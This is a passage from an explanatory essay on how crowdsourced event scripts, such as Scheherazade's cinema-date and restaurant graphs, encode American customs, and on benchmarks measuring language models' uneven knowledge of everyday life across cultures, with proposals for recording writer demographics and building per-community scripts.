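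Psychologists had found a similar pattern long before Scheherazade. For *Young Singles' Scripts for a First Date* (1989), Suzanna Rose and Irene Frieze asked American college students to list what a man and a woman typically do on a first date. In the students' lists, the man planned the date, picked the woman up and paid, while the woman mostly prepared for the date and responded to him. In a 1993 study, Rose and Frieze also asked students about dates they had actually been on, and found much the same division of roles.

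The similarity suggests that Li's writers drew on a script that many Americans already shared, and that the assigned characters only added names to it. The writers were probably not mostly men, since 55% of the American workers in the survey by Difallah and colleagues were women. But Rose and Frieze also gave their students a man and a woman to write about, so their studies don't show what people would write if they could choose who filled the roles.

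A direct test would give one group of workers the original opening line, a second group a line that begins with Sally, and a third a line about two men or two women. If John still drove in the second group's stories, the order of the names could not explain it. At Li's rates of $0.60 to $1 per story, three groups of 60 would cost $108 to $180.

In other situations, the assigned cast influenced the stories more. John is the robber and Sally the teller in the bank robbery, so the writers could not have a woman rob the bank. In the affair stories, John is the unfaithful partner and Sally the wife. But in the fast-food examples that Li and colleagues print, both a John and a Mary appear as customers who order and eat.

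The date also reflects a place where people drive to the cinema. The graph includes driving to the theater, parking and walking back to the car, but it has no event for a bus journey.

Buying popcorn before finding seats is another local custom. Li and colleagues write that an agent accompanying a person to the cinema should know to do this, and warn that getting the time wrong can cause breakdowns in communication. Li also cites as an advantage of integer programming that it puts buying drinks before finding seats. In India, cinemas commonly stop the film for an intermission, when many people buy their snacks. An agent with the American graph would treat buying them then as a mistake.

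### How people remember other people's routines

People who know a foreign culture only slightly may be unreliable sources for its scripts, because they interpret what they see through their own scripts. Richard Harris and colleagues tested this with American and Mexican readers in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Story Memory* (1992). They wrote stories about everyday activities in two versions, one following American custom and the other Mexican. Readers later tended to remember stories from the other culture as closer to their own customs than they were.

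An American who writes about a job interview in Japan from memory may fill the gaps with steps from American interviews. Bower and colleagues found the same error when students recalled script actions they had never read, but here the script comes from the wrong culture. Other Americans would probably fill the gaps with the same steps, so the program would count the errors as agreement. Collecting more stories by visitors could therefore make a false script look more certain.

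The study doesn't show how large this effect would be in crowdsourced stories. Harris and colleagues tested memory for short texts, whereas someone who has lived in Japan for years has seen many real visits and interviews. Visitors also notice some steps that local people take for granted. They might help by proposing steps that local writers leave out, as long as local people then check them.

In *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020), Anurag Acharya, Kartik Talamadupula and Mark Finlayson asked crowd workers in the United States and India about the same six rituals: births, coming of age, marriages, funerals, New Year and birthdays. They recorded each answer's country so they could look for knowledge that distinguished the two groups. Scheherazade's method would have combined the answers and kept the more common version of each detail.

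Their design suits events that both countries have, but only if the events are closely comparable. "Wedding" can mean a ceremony of under an hour in one place and several days of events in another. Dividing people by country is also coarse. India has many religions and languages, and its crowd workers come mostly from its English-speaking, educated population. An "Indian" script learned from them could erase regional customs just as a pooled script erases Indian ones.

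### What language models know of other countries' customs

A language model is trained on text from many more places than any group of crowd workers could come from. But people write much more about some places, and in some languages, than others. Researchers have measured the effect of this imbalance on models by asking them about everyday life in different countries.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has 52,600 question-and-answer pairs about daily life in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. The questions cover ordinary matters that encyclopedias rarely explain, such as what people eat at birthday celebrations. Language models tested on it did better on cultures that are well represented online. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 57 percentage points higher on its best culture than on its worst in short-answer questions.

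*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,696 questions about 45 regions, on subjects from food to greetings. Five people checked each question. In the harder version, a model has to judge each possible answer to a question separately and get them all right. People answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, while the models ranged from 28.7% to 61.5%. GPT-4o did best, and models generally did worse on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East.

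The models in *CulturalBench* had particular difficulty with questions that have several correct answers, such as which utensils people in China usually use, and tended to choose just one. In a script, this replaces several versions of a routine with one common version, as Scheherazade's test for order does.

AI companies have since replaced the tested models several times, so current models probably score higher. The unequal amount of text about different places will likely remain a problem for longer, because new models are still trained on what people have written. The tests also measure knowledge of single facts. A model could correctly name what people eat at a birthday in Ethiopia and still put the events of the celebration in the wrong order, or add steps from an American party.

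Language models also raise a problem for new crowdsourced collections, because a worker can ask one to write the story. The researcher would then attribute the model's description of a custom to a person who lives where it is practiced.

### Keeping more than one custom

The simplest change would be to store the share of writers who agree with each arrow. In the example about paying, the confidence is 0.82, but only 57% of writers paid before eating. If the graph also recorded that 26 of the 60 writers paid after eating, a storyteller could use both orders, and a robot could accept either from a customer. This requires no information about the writers, and Scheherazade already counts how many stories put each event first. But it wouldn't explain why the writers disagree, and a robot in a particular restaurant would still need to know whether customers there pay first.

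Researchers could find out by asking writers about themselves. Difallah and colleagues asked workers for their gender, year of birth, marital status, household size, income and location, which took about 30 seconds to answer. At the same rate of five cents per person, asking 60 writers would add $3 to the cost of a graph. The answers could show, for example, that the 26 writers who pay after eating are mostly over 50 or mostly live in one country. Researchers would need to publish the answers with care, because someone could identify the only writer from a small country.

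With ten writers from one group, the program could order two events with a confidence of 0.998 if all ten mentioned both in the same order. It would still miss many events, such as one that only three of the ten mention, because it needs roughly four similar sentences to identify an event. Recording where the writers live is therefore enough to detect some differences in order, but not to learn a complete script for a small group.

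Building a separate graph for each community solves this, but it requires a full set of stories from each one. Suppose the 34 writers who pay first live in one country and the 26 who pay afterwards live in another. Two separate graphs would each contain the right order with a confidence close to 1, while a single graph would be wrong for everyone in the second country. At Li's estimate of $36 to $80 per graph, covering ten communities would cost $360 to $800 for each situation.

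It is difficult to choose the communities in advance. Whether a couple drive to the cinema may depend more on living in a city than on nationality, and who pays may depend more on age. Researchers could instead group writers who describe the situation in similar ways, then check what the members of each group have in common. This would need more stories than building a single graph, but it wouldn't assume that nationality matters most.

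For countries with few workers on Mechanical Turk, researchers would have to recruit and pay writers locally. Local recruitment is also becoming more attractive because of problems with the quality of Mechanical Turk data. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (2025) reports that, in data from 2024, workers missed many attention checks when researchers recruited them without restrictions or required only an approval rate of 95% or more. Many also tended to give the same answer to consecutive questions. Stricter requirements would shrink the pool of workers, affecting the small groups from less common countries first.

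Local writers should also be able to use their own language. Scheherazade can't currently process stories in other languages, because its parser and WordNet are for English. Translating the stories could lose distinctions, such as those between forms of address that English doesn't have. A language model that compares whole sentences could group the steps in the original language, though speakers of that language would need to check the groups.

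Local people would need a say in the prompts as well, since writers can vary only what a prompt leaves open. If the prompt asks for a story about John and Sally's date at a cinema, a writer in Samoa can choose who drives and who pays, but can't show whether young people there go on dates.
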